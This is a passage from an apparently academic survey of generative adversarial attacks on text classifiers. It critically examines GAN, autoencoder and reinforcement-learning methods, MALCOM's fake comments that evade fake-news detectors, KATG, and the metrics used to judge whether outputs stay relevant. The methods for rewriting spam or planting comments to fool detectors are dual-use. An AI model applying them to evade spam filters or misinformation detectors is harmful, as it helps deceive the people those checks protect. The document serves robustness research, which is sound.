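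She also trained on only the 171 spam messages that the filter classified with the least confidence, where small changes should have more effect. These runs also collapsed, but one rewrite did change the filter's classification, moving the score from 0.008 to 0.984. The original message came from the "son of the late former president" of a country, and the rewrite contained the words "am kind of of president - president president ceo".

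Later work kept the combined reward but changed how its parts combine. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, still used a weighted sum of misclassification, similarity in meaning and similarity in wording. But they first trained the generator on five million pairs of paraphrases with added misspellings, so that it started with some ability to reword a sentence. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) measures similarity with an entailment model, which checks whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other.

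A more thorough repair replaces the sum with a gate. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, start from a pretrained paraphrasing model and use the reward

$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0,\, \min(\alpha,\; \eta\, \delta(x,x')\, [f(x)_y - f(x')_y])\big)$$

where $f(\cdot)_y$ is the target model's confidence in the correct label $y$, $\eta$ scales the reward and $\alpha$ caps it. The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every check and 0 otherwise. Among other things, the rewrite must have a cosine of at least 0.8 with the original and must not contradict it according to an entailment model. A string of jargon would fail the cosine check and earn nothing, however completely it fooled the classifier.

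Even so, Roth and colleagues had to add two more checks by trial and error, since checks catch only the faults they test for. One limits the difference in length, because the model otherwise produced very short sentences. The other stops the text from starting or ending with a word like "however", which softened it regardless of its true class. Roth and colleagues think training difficulties like Wong's probably explain why few researchers have pursued GANs and autoencoders for this purpose.

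### One discriminator per class

Wong suggested bringing back a true discriminator, updated during training, to improve the quality of the text. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, using one discriminator for each class. They wanted an unrestricted attack because a paired attack can produce only as many examples as the attacker has labelled texts. Their system can carry out both kinds of attack. When it generates a positive review from scratch, the review should read as positive but be labelled negative by the target model.

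The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a review into a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the program draws the code at random from that range. The decoder receives the code together with a vector for the desired class, and writes the text. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \phi\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \sum_{k} \mathcal{L}^{k}_{\text{disc}}$$

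with the sum running over the classes. The autoencoder term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for a review $x$. The part with $\log p(x \mid z)$ is small when the decoder rebuilds the review from its code. The KL part, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$. That makes it possible to sample a code later without having a review to encode. As Zhao, Kim and colleagues had found, a variational autoencoder for text tends to ignore its code. Ren and colleagues counter this by raising $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1 and by randomly hiding words from the decoder during training.

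The attack term is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log P_{\text{target}}(y_t)]$, where $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. It equals 2.3 when the target model gives that label a probability of 0.1, and falls to 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The gradient reaches the generator through the target model and Gumbel-softmax, so during training the attacker needs full access to the target model, here a convolutional classifier called TextCNN. The setting $\phi$ controls how much the attack term counts.

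The discriminator term for class $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{k}_{\text{disc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X_k}[\log D_k(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim X'_k}[\log(1 - D_k(x'))]$$

which is the original GAN game, played within one class. $X_k$ stands for the real reviews of the class and $X'_k$ for the generated ones that are supposed to belong to it. A generated "positive" review must therefore look negative to the target model and look like a real positive review to the discriminator. Both can happen only where the target model is wrong about what positive reviews look like, which is where adversarial examples lie.

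### Success rates and variety

In the paired setting, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of short reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset and 92.8% of longer ones from IMDB. TextBugger, an attack that misspells important words or swaps them for synonyms, reached 85.1% and 90.5%. If Ren and colleagues attacked the whole Rotten Tomatoes test set, their attack succeeded on about 21 more reviews there than TextBugger. They also give $\phi$ as 9 in the text but 5 in the table of results.

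Ren and colleagues checked the paired outputs only by example. In one, an IMDB reviewer complains about the film adaptation of a novel by Isabel Allende. The attack changed "read the novel" to "love the book" and "liked" to "loved", kept the verdict "i think it sucks", and moved the classifier from 98% negative to 94% positive. They call the substitution fluent, but "i love the book some years ago" is ungrammatical.

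Once trained, the generator produces a text in 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for TextBugger. Training on Rotten Tomatoes takes about an hour, so the generator saves time overall only after about 100,000 texts. The dataset's 10,662 reviews are far too few for a paired attack to reach that number, but an unrestricted attack isn't limited by the number of reviews.

For the unrestricted attack, they generated 50,000 texts at each setting of $\phi$ and counted how often the target model's predicted class differed from the intended class. Without the attack and discriminator terms, the classes differed for 10.3% of texts on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. With the full model, the rate rose above 90% on both datasets.

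Ren and colleagues measured variety in a million generated texts by comparing four-word sequences. On average, less than 18% of the sequences in a generated text also occur in the training data, so the generator isn't simply copying reviews. But garbled text would also have a low overlap, because nonsense rarely occurs in training data.

Ren and colleagues call a generated text unique if no other single generated text contains more than 80% of its four-word sequences. More than 70% of the million texts met this standard, but it is lenient. A 20-word review has 17 such sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters four of them, or 24%, so two reviews that differ in a single word can both count as unique. Up to 30% of the texts were even more similar to another text. Ren and colleagues don't report the share of unique texts for real reviews or for a word-substitution attack, so the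 claim of greater variety lacks a comparison.

They also added 4,000 of the texts to the Rotten Tomatoes training set. After retraining, the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 further adversarial texts rose from 0 to over 90%, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady. The same generator produced both sets of adversarial texts, so the classifier may only have learned to recognise that generator's output.

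### What the discriminators contribute

The most informative experiment removes the discriminators and leaves everything else in place.

| Dataset | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Loss per word | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 2.79 | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 7.32 | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 2.88 | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 7.41 | 12% |

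The version without discriminators has a slightly higher success rate, but only about one in seven of its texts has the label it was generated to have. Comparing the models by success rate alone would therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

Ren and colleagues say they got the validity figures by "manually" evaluating 100 randomly chosen texts per setting. They don't say who the judges were, how many people read each text, or whether the judges knew which model had written it. With 100 texts, chance could move each figure by seven to nine points either way, much less than the 60-point gap. Bias is a more serious concern if the judges knew which model had written each text, though it would have to be very strong to produce a gap that wide.

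According to Ren and colleagues, the collapse happens because a generator that has to write a positive review the target model labels negative can do so most easily by adding a few negative words such as "bad". People then read the review as negative too. The discriminator for positive reviews would detect those words.

The loss per word doesn't fit this account. Ren and colleagues call it perplexity, but their formula gives the average negative log-probability of each word under a language model, and perplexity is normally the exponential of that. If the logarithms are natural, the rise in loss from 2.79 to 7.32 means that perplexity rose from about 16 to about 1,500. Predicting the next word went from being as hard as picking one of 16 equally likely words to picking one of 1,500. A few insertions of "bad" can't explain such a large increase. If one word in ten had changed, each change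 would have had to add about 45 to the total loss, but a blind guess from a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives a loss of only about 10. Most of the text must have been incoherent, and many reviews probably failed because no one could tell what they meant.

A similar attack without discriminators failed in this way. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to rebuild Yelp reviews while fooling a classifier, with another loss term to keep the word vectors similar. Two annotators judged that only 12% of the outputs from an early version kept the original sentiment and that 8% had changed it. They couldn't tell for the other 80%.

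Xu and colleagues then raised the 12% to 68% without adding a discriminator. Aiming for lower confidence in the wrong label, such as 60% instead of 100%, brought the figure to 46%. Using word vectors that keep opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" apart brought it to 64%. The last four points came from copying most of the review word for word and letting the generator rewrite only the words that most affected the classifier's prediction. But these attacks were much weaker, leaving the classifier 74% to 77% accurate, whereas those of Ren and colleagues fooled their classifier more than 90% of the time. For attacks that strong, there is evidence only that the discriminators help.

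It is unclear which property of the discriminators produces the gain. Each one favours text that reads both like a real review and like a review of the right class. A single discriminator for all reviews would favour only realism, but Ren and colleagues didn't try this. Given how incoherent the text was without any discriminator, realism may account for much of the gain.

A discriminator of this kind can't enforce relevance, because it receives one text at a time and compares it with a whole class, not with the review that the generator started from. A fluent positive review of a different film would pass. In the paired setting, only the reconstruction part of the loss ties the output to its source, and the attack term conflicts with it.

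### MALCOM: a comment that fits the article

Some fake news detectors use the comments under an article as well as the article itself. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) attacks these detectors by adding a comment. The attacker doesn't need to control the article, and a new comment can't change whether the article is true, so keeping the attack valid takes almost no effort. But moderators may delete an irrelevant comment, so *MALCOM* explicitly trains its generator to write comments relevant to the article's topic.

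Their generator takes an article and a random vector and writes a comment word by word. Its loss is the plain sum of four terms. One rewards imitation of the real comments in the training data, another comes from a discriminator that compares real comments with generated ones, and a third rewards the label that the attacker wants. The relevance term uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two collections:

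$$\mathrm{MMD} = \Big[\mathbb{E}\,k(t, t') + \mathbb{E}\,k(c, c') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(t, c)\Big]^{1/2}$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are headlines, $c$ and $c'$ are generated comments, and $k$ is a similarity score. The distance shrinks as comments become more similar to headlines. The usual form of the measure compares the whole set of comments with the whole set of headlines, so comments could score well even if each appeared under the wrong headline. The version Le and colleagues print pairs each comment with its own headline in the last term, which should tie the two more closely. At the end, the program writes several comments for each article and keeps the one whose topics match best.

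They used GossipCop, a dataset of celebrity news, to test what each part contributes. "Style" in the table covers both the discriminator and the relevance term. Topic coherency compares the comment's mix of topics with the article's.

| Training terms besides imitation | Topic coherency | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.727 | 39.2% |
| style | 0.769 | 43.4% |
| attack | 0.659 | 98.6% |
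| style and attack | 0.730 | 98.1% |

The attack term lowers coherency, and the style terms restore it with almost no loss in attack success. The coherency score makes the method look better than it is, though, because the program also uses it to choose which comment to keep. Real comments taken from related articles scored only 0.585, so the measure seems to favour text packed with topical words over what people write. Under the headline "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore", the generator wrote "why do we need to ruin this season", which would fit under almost any article about television. In a user study, people did little better than chance at distinguishing generated comments from human ones, but the study didn't test whether the comments suited the article.

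The same line of attack continues with newer generators: *CogniDir* (2025) tests a detector against malicious comments written by several large language models.

### KATG: keywords from the other class

*KATG* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2022) exploits a known tendency of classifiers to associate a class with words that have nothing to do with it. If most reviews that mention a certain phone are negative, the phone's name alone may push a classifier towards labelling a new review negative. KATG mixes such words into a sentence of the opposite class. It looks for nouns that matter little to the classifier's decision but occur far more often in the other class, and picks six sentences from that class containing them. One encoder processes the original sentence, another compresses the six into a single vector, and a decoder generates a new sentence from both outputs.

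Two loss terms are meant to keep the content and the class. The cycle-consistency loss penalises the generator unless it can turn the new sentence back into the original. Shen and colleagues call the other term the adversarial loss, which is misleading because it rewards the generator when the discriminator, itself a text classifier, assigns the correct class. This term is $-\log p_D(c_i \mid x^*)$, where $c_i$ is the class of the original sentence and $x^*$ is the new sentence. The program then discards every sentence that the discriminator assigns to a different class. No term rewards the generator when the target model misclassifies a sentence, and the target model affects training only through the choice of keywords.

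The sentences worked better as training data than those of earlier attacks. Adding them raised TextCNN's accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 80.6% to 82.4%, while adding TextFooler's sentences lowered it to 80.0%. The choice of keywords also mattered, as average accuracy on adversarial sentences from four other attacks fell from 84.5% to 77.7% when Shen and colleagues picked the six sentences at random instead.

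The paper's own example shows how much content can be lost. A satisfied customer writes that a bicycle is good, that he used it for a long time, and that he changed only because he "got tired of the same old bike". In KATG's version, he praises an iPhone and is tired of "the old expensive Blackberry". The review is still positive and keeps its structure, but it is now about a different product. Even so, a sentence encoder gave KATG's outputs an average similarity of 0.89 to their originals, against 0.73 for TextFooler's. Shen and colleagues report no human judgements of similarity or class.

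## How often are the outputs irrelevant, and how can that be measured?

A generated sentence can be "irrelevant" in three ways. Its content may have changed, as when the attack by Zhao and colleagues turned a man walking his dog into a man winning a race. Its correct label may have changed, as when TextFooler turned a review praising a film as "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one that calls it "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which most readers would take as negative. Or it may make no sense, like the GAN-generated sentence "a white preforming is lying on a beach".

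A sentence with new content can still expose an error if its correct label is known. If the correct label has changed, the sentence may not expose an error. A senseless sentence has no correct label, so no answer to it counts as an error.

### Where the complaint comes from

The complaint that GAN attacks produce irrelevant sentences comes from *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a rival attack that changes a chosen attribute of the text. Wang and colleagues write that attacks on an intermediate representation "can often lead to generations that are not related to the input". Their evidence is two sentence pairs in a table, both produced by Zhao and colleagues' attack. In one, "two friends waiting for a family together" became "the two workers are married".

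The two outputs look unrelated to their originals, but the originals are also odd. The one about the friends has no main verb, and the other is "a girl is playing at a looking man". The table may show the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the sentences that people wrote, in which case some of the content was lost before the search began. The table also leaves out the premises, so a reader can't check whether the correct labels stayed the same.

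Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the two pairs, and they don't count how often the GAN attack produces unrelated sentences. Even if they had drawn the pairs at random, an attack that produced unrelated sentences only a quarter of the time would have a one in sixteen chance of doing so in both pairs. They also left the GAN attack out of their measured comparisons, which cover only TextFooler, the genetic attack and their own method.

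The pilot study by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often outputs are irrelevant. In up to 42% of responses, participants found no similarity to the original, but the study covered only 20 sentence pairs. The complaint therefore has some support, but neither paper gives a reliable rate.

### Word overlap

Most papers use automatic scores in place of human readers. The commonest is BLEU, which measures how much of the output's wording also occurs in the original:

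$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the original, and $b$ is a penalty for outputs shorter than the original. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

Morris and colleagues give the motorbike review as an example of an attack that failed to preserve meaning. The full original is "Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride." TextFooler changed three of its 13 words. The new version keeps 10 of 13 single words, 8 of 12 two-word sequences, 6 of 11 three-word sequences and 5 of 10 four-word sequences. This gives it a BLEU score of 61.

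A stricter test is entailment in both directions, which requires each sentence to imply the other. This output fails in both directions, because a film can be either riveting or baffling without being the other. The table applies both measures to this output, to a paraphrase made up for comparison, and to the GAN's sentence about the workers. The last column gives a human reader's judgement.

| Output | BLEU-4 | Does each sentence imply the other? |
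|---|---|---|
| Jagger, Stoppard and director Michael Apted deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike. | 61 | no |
| Director Michael Apted, Jagger and Stoppard have made a gripping film that is more romantic than you'd expect. | 0 | yes |
| The two workers are married. | 0 | no |

The good paraphrase and the unrelated sentence both get a BLEU score of zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the original, though some programs smooth such scores to slightly above zero. BLEU therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and it scores the failed substitution higher than both.

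Researchers also interpret BLEU scores in opposite ways. Zhao, Kim and colleagues treated a fall in BLEU as lost content when they tested their autoencoder, while the *CAT-Gen* paper treats a low BLEU score against the input as a sign of diversity. By that standard, a generator that answered every input with "The two workers are married" would look extremely diverse, although it wrote only one sentence. To measure variety, researchers have to compare the outputs with each other, and they have to check separately that the outputs still fit their originals.

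### Sentence encoders and entailment models

A sentence encoder would detect the paraphrase more easily, because it compares vectors instead of words. Morris and colleagues report that encoder scores match human judgement better than word overlap does. Scores from TextFooler's encoder have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard similarity benchmark, which leaves about 39% of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

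The scores are also hard to interpret without human readers. Morris and colleagues had to require a cosine of 0.98 between the two sentences before people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They also required 0.9 between each swapped word and its replacement, where TextFooler requires only 0.5. When they dropped the word check and kept the sentence check, the attack success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. The sentence check alone therefore let through many swaps that the word check would have blocked, though they didn't test how many of those swaps readers would have accepted. They set the thresholds for swaps of a few words, and the same sentence cut-off might reject most good paraphrases from a generator that rewrites the whole sentence.

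A high average similarity is also weaker evidence of relevance when the attack selected its outputs by that same score. The program tries many candidates and keeps those that fool the target model and pass the encoder's similarity check. Some of these will pass only because the encoder made a mistake. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that earlier evaluations overlooked such cases, and proposes attacking the similarity check directly to see how easily it fails.

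An entailment model can automate the test in the table, but it is a classifier and makes errors too. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents adversarial versions of five standard language tasks, including MNLI, a large entailment dataset. DeBERTa, the best of the ten models tested, was right on about 91% of ordinary MNLI pairs but only 52% to 58% of adversarial ones. Newer models may do better, but using an entailment model to check attacks is still risky because attacks can fool it.

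Even with a perfect entailment model, requiring entailment in both directions would be too strict for some purposes. "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" implies "A man is playing an electric guitar", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the shorter sentence doesn't mention a stage. Most people would still call the shorter sentence relevant. Requiring entailment in only one direction is too lenient, since "A person exists" would then pass as a version of either sentence.

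### Fluency scores

Perplexity can help find senseless sentences, but it doesn't compare them with the original. "The two workers are married" is ordinary English and should score well whatever sentence it came from.

The result also depends heavily on the language model. In the *CAT-Gen* experiments, TextFooler's sentences had a perplexity of 1,854 with one model and 337 with another. The sentences from *CAT-Gen* scored as the most fluent with two of the three language models, but TextFooler's scored better with the third.

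Grammar checkers have a similar weakness. Morris and colleagues recommend them over human judges because grammar follows rules. But when Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same checker on their adversarial texts, it found errors in only 17.7%, whereas people who saw the texts beside the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

### Human judgement

Human ratings depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the output was similar to the original, so their figures may be too favourable to the GAN.

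Human labels also need a baseline from unaltered text, such as the 88.8% for reviews in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Annotators for *Adversarial GLUE* had to pass a test on ordinary examples. Those who passed were then right on 89.2% of film reviews but only 80.4% of MNLI pairs, so some apparent label changes in entailment will be ordinary human disagreement.

### How often word substitution fails

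According to the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, around 90% of the examples from automatic attacks either change the meaning or mislead human annotators as well. The paper's appendix doesn't support this claim, because programs had removed most of those examples before any person read them.

A program first discarded examples that failed to fool two other models, then those with more than 15% of their words changed. Five annotators labelled each remaining example, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed on a label and that label matched the original. An example that fools only one model may still be valid, so the first filter doesn't test whether the meaning changed.

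The appendix lists the losses at each step for five word-level attacks. The table below gives the averages per 100 successful attacks, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Task | Reached the annotators | Fewer than four agreed | Agreed on a different label | Share rejected by the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 22.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 53% |
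| Entailment (MNLI) | 19.3 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 71% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 22.6 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 58% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 17.9 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 15.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 68% |

So annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the adversarial examples they read. Part of this is ordinary disagreement. If annotators make errors independently and at the rates above, about a quarter of unaltered MNLI pairs and about 9% of unaltered film reviews would fail the same test. The adversarial examples failed far more often, even though the program had already removed the most heavily altered ones.

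*Adversarial GLUE* doesn't include a GAN attack. The most similar attack it includes is *T3*, which changes a sentence's code in an autoencoder. Across the five tasks, the four filtering steps together removed 89% to 97% of the *T3* examples, a similar share to the 87% to 98% removed for the word-level attacks. The appendix doesn't show how many of the *T3* examples the annotators rejected.

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people the outputs of nine word-substitution attacks without first filtering them automatically. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews the original label, but the attacks differed widely. For BAE and CLARE, which use a pretrained language model to propose replacement words, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than chance. Yet participants rated CLARE's texts as clearer in meaning than those of almost any other attack. A language model proposes words that fit the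 context, so it can replace "gripping" with "dull" in "a gripping film", which reverses the sentiment but leaves the sentence clear.

The same survey shows that a text can keep its label after losing some of its meaning. Participants rated how well each altered text preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and the average was 2.11. Attacks with higher ratings tended to keep the label more often. One exception was an older attack, named Kuleshov after its lead author, which scored 2.09 for meaning even though participants gave 86.8% of its texts the original label. The number of changed words had no detectable effect on validity, so limiting edits doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same.

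The drop that Morris and colleagues saw on film reviews under stricter limits was typical of their five datasets, on which TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. They also found that loose limits had distorted an earlier comparison in which TextFooler seemed stronger than the genetic attack. When both attacks had the same limits, the genetic attack did slightly better, succeeding 95.0% of the time against TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

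None of these evaluations tested a GAN, so they cannot show whether GANs are worse than word substitution. Ren and colleagues reported 75% validity on film reviews, close to the 71.9% in the survey, but their check was small and poorly documented. GAN outputs probably lose more of the original content, since a substitution attack leaves most of the sentence in place. It is less clear that GANs change the correct label more often.

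### Whether relevance is required

An unrestricted attack has no original sentence to match, so its outputs only need to be valid. The same is true of sentences generated as extra training data, where a new topic may even help.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, treat keeping the meaning and keeping the label as separate requirements. They also describe tests that deliberately change the correct label and check whether the model's prediction changes to match. "The man is lost in a bed" could serve in such a test if someone first labelled it correctly. But human labelling is expensive, and attackers generate sentences automatically partly to avoid it.

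A paired attack avoids labeling each new sentence by copying the original's label, which works only if the new sentence means much the same thing. When the man walking his dog became a man winning a race, the label stayed correct only by luck. So relevance is the main reason to trust the label in a paired test. Relevance also helps to explain the error. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know why a model's decision changes and what a user could do to prevent it. If only one word has changed, that word is the likely cause, but if the whole sentence is new, comparing the pair gives very little evidence of the cause.

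The requirements for an adversarial text depend on its purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts obvious errors only if the aim is to make the model more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues apply a similar standard to attacks that must also get past human readers. They describe a fake news item that escaped a detector after a program changed some names, one of them to "Donald Hobo". They don't count it as a threat because no reader would believe it.

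In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question the demand that changes go unnoticed. They tested attacks and defences on a new benchmark, Advbench, which they propose as a starting point for research on security. Visible changes don't always harm the attacker. Morris and colleagues mention people who upload illegal copies of documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as they can still understand it.

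This argument concerns how noticeable a change is, so it doesn't justify losing the content. A spammer can use strange spelling, but the message still has to advertise the product. If a GAN turns an advertisement for insurance into a fluent note about a meeting, the note may get through the filter but no longer advertises insurance.

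## Why do the generated sentences lose the original's content?

A GAN attack can lose content at five points: the discriminator's objective, the conversion of the sentence to a latent vector, the layout of the latent space, the search, and the test for success. Some of these causes are demonstrated, either by a published formula or algorithm or by direct measurement. Results from similar models support others, and a few are only inferences. How much each contributes is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues didn't switch them off one at a time.

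### A discriminator without the original

The critic in their attack, like the per-class discriminators of Ren and colleagues, never receives the sentence under attack, so it can't check whether the output keeps that sentence's content. Suppose a program replaced each film review in a collection with the next one on the list. Its outputs would be real reviews in exactly the right proportions, so no discriminator could do better than chance, and the GAN objective would reach its optimum even though every output might be about the wrong film.

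This follows from the formula, and there is evidence that it makes sentences lose content in practice. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues raised the weight of the GAN term in their autoencoder (ARAE) from 1 to 10, word overlap with the original fell from 31 to 20.

Giving the generator the original sentence helps, but it doesn't ensure that the output keeps the original's content. In *Feature-aware Conditional GAN for Category Text Generation*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) built a generator that receives a source sentence and a required category. Their discriminator checks only whether the output is realistic and belongs to that category, so it wouldn't penalise a generator that ignored the source. They claim only that the outputs correlate with the source "to some extent".

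A fuller remedy is to give the discriminator both texts. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, did this for summarisation and for writing questions about a text. Their discriminator learns by maximising

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(X,Y)\in H}\log D(X,Y) + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(X,Y)\in G}\log\big(1-D(X,Y)\big)$$

where $H$ contains inputs $X$ paired with texts $Y$ that people wrote for them, and $G$ contains the same kind of pairs with generated texts. The program that returns the next review would now fail, because the two films wouldn't match. But the method needs a human-written counterpart for every input, which for a paired attack means a large collection of paraphrases. The generator would then learn to write the kinds of paraphrase in that collection, so some variety would probably go, and some attack success with it.

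### Losses before the search starts

The search starts from a reconstruction of the sentence, and ARAE's reconstructions are imperfect. Its error on unscrambled sentences was about twice that of a plain autoencoder. The inverter probably loses more of the content, though Zhao and colleagues give no figure. Their generator turns 100 numbers into a code of 300, so the codes it can produce form a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 300-dimensional space. If a sentence's code lies off that surface, no latent vector reproduces that code exactly, and fine-tuning the vector can only find a nearby point on the surface.

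A bad reconstruction can even be counted as a successful attack. The algorithm compares the label of each new sentence with the label of the original, not the reconstruction. If the reconstruction has drifted far enough from the original to get a different label, most sentences near it will get that label too. The program then reports an adversarial example at a distance of almost zero. Checking the target model's label for the reconstruction before the search would reveal these cases.

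Autoencoders that reconstruct their input better can generate worse sentences. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), who are not the team behind KATG, compared five text autoencoders on Yelp reviews. One was the adversarial autoencoder, which uses a discriminator to push its codes towards a fixed noise distribution. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, but random points in its latent space decoded to poor sentences. A standard variational autoencoder reproduced almost none of its input. When the researchers hid words from the decoder, as Ren and colleagues did in their attack, the BLEU score between input and reconstruction never rose above 12.8.

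An attacker can discard every original whose generated version is garbled, but this lowers the attack success rate measured over all originals. The remaining sentences are probably the plain, common ones, which also reduces variety.

### Neighbours with different meanings

The search relies on small moves in the latent space making small changes in meaning. Shen and colleagues prove that training an adversarial autoencoder doesn't ensure this. They show that, given a set of training sentences and an equal number of latent points, the best reconstruction score a decoder can reach is the same however the sentences are matched one-to-one with the points. They assume an encoder flexible enough to produce any matching, a decoder whose output changes at a limited rate as the point moves, and codes that already look like the noise distribution.

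The generated sentences lose the original's content because the objective treats each sentence as a distinct symbol and contains no information about which sentences resemble each other. Suppose there are two sentences about dogs, two about guitars, and four latent points in two close pairs. Assigning one dog sentence and one guitar sentence to each pair scores exactly as well as assigning both dog sentences to one pair and both guitar sentences to the other.

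They also tested this on artificial data. They made five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, then produced 100 variants of each by flipping every digit with a probability of 0.2. Two variants of the same sequence differ in about 16 places on average, and variants of different sequences in about 25. An adversarial autoencoder learned to reproduce all 500 variants perfectly, but it mixed the five groups together in its latent space.

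Real reviews gave similar results. For the sentence "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable", the five nearest neighbours in the adversarial autoencoder's latent space included "my cashier did not smile, barely said hello" and a sentence about a bland crab sandwich. A small step from the waitress sentence could therefore change the subject, the sentiment, or both.

Shen and colleagues then took the ten test sentences closest in wording to each sentence and counted how many were also among its nearest neighbours in the latent space. Fewer than 1% were for ARAE, the type of autoencoder that Zhao and colleagues used. Zhao, Kim and colleagues had found that ARAE recovers scrambled sentences better than a plain autoencoder. Both can be true because a latent space can be smoother than an unregularised one and still place most similarly worded sentences far apart.

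The poor layout is therefore demonstrated for ARAE on Yelp, as measured by shared wording, which is only a rough guide to shared meaning. The attack used a different encoder and different data, but its own outputs also support this cause. For example, the neighbours of the beach sentence all left out the beach.

Shen and colleagues propose denoising as a remedy. During training, they delete random words from each sentence before encoding it, and the decoder has to rebuild the full version. After a few deletions, two similar sentences may look the same, so the input no longer shows which one the decoder should rebuild. The decoder rebuilds them better if their codes are close together, because it can then give both sentences a high probability. With denoising, the share of similarly worded sentences that were also neighbours in the latent space was 1.5 to 2 times that of the ordinary adversarial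 autoencoder.

To test whether this helps with rewriting, they computed the difference between the average codes of positive and negative reviews, then added or subtracted it at three sizes to change a review's sentiment.

| Model | Step size | Sentiment changed, according to a classifier | BLEU with the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial autoencoder | 1 | 7.2% | 86.0 | 33.7 |
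| Adversarial autoencoder | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With denoising | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With denoising | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With denoising | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 61.8 |

Denoising made the output far more fluent, but it's doubtful that it kept more of the content. Linear interpolation between the first two denoising rows gives a BLEU of about 28 when 57.5% of reviews change sentiment, compared with 27.4 for the ordinary model. Denoising also organises neighbouring sentences better, which should leave fewer unexpected sentences near the original, so an attack would have to search further or fail more often.

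### A search that goes as far as it must

The published pseudocode shows that the simple search by Zhao and colleagues has no maximum distance and that the hybrid search doesn't check similarity within its limit.

Some evidence also suggests that larger moves in latent space lose more content. In the sentiment experiment, each larger step preserved less of the input's wording. In the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, the sentences generated for the classifier that needed larger moves were also less similar to the originals. Li and colleagues add that most regions of an autoencoder's latent space don't correspond to any realistic sentence, so larger moves may also reduce fluency.

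One remedy is to stop the search at a fixed latent distance and report a failure if it has found no adversarial example. This lowers the attack success rate, most of all for the models that are hardest to fool. Latent distance is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning, so the limit would still accept some unrelated sentences nearby and reject good paraphrases further away. Requiring a minimum similarity between the original and generated sentences is more direct, but most of TextFooler's attacks failed under the strict limits that Morris and colleagues set.

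### Label changes that count as successes

The attack counts a label change as a success, as its definition and outputs such as "The man is lost in a bed" show. This criterion favours the sentences that differ most from the original, although it doesn't push the generator away from the original.

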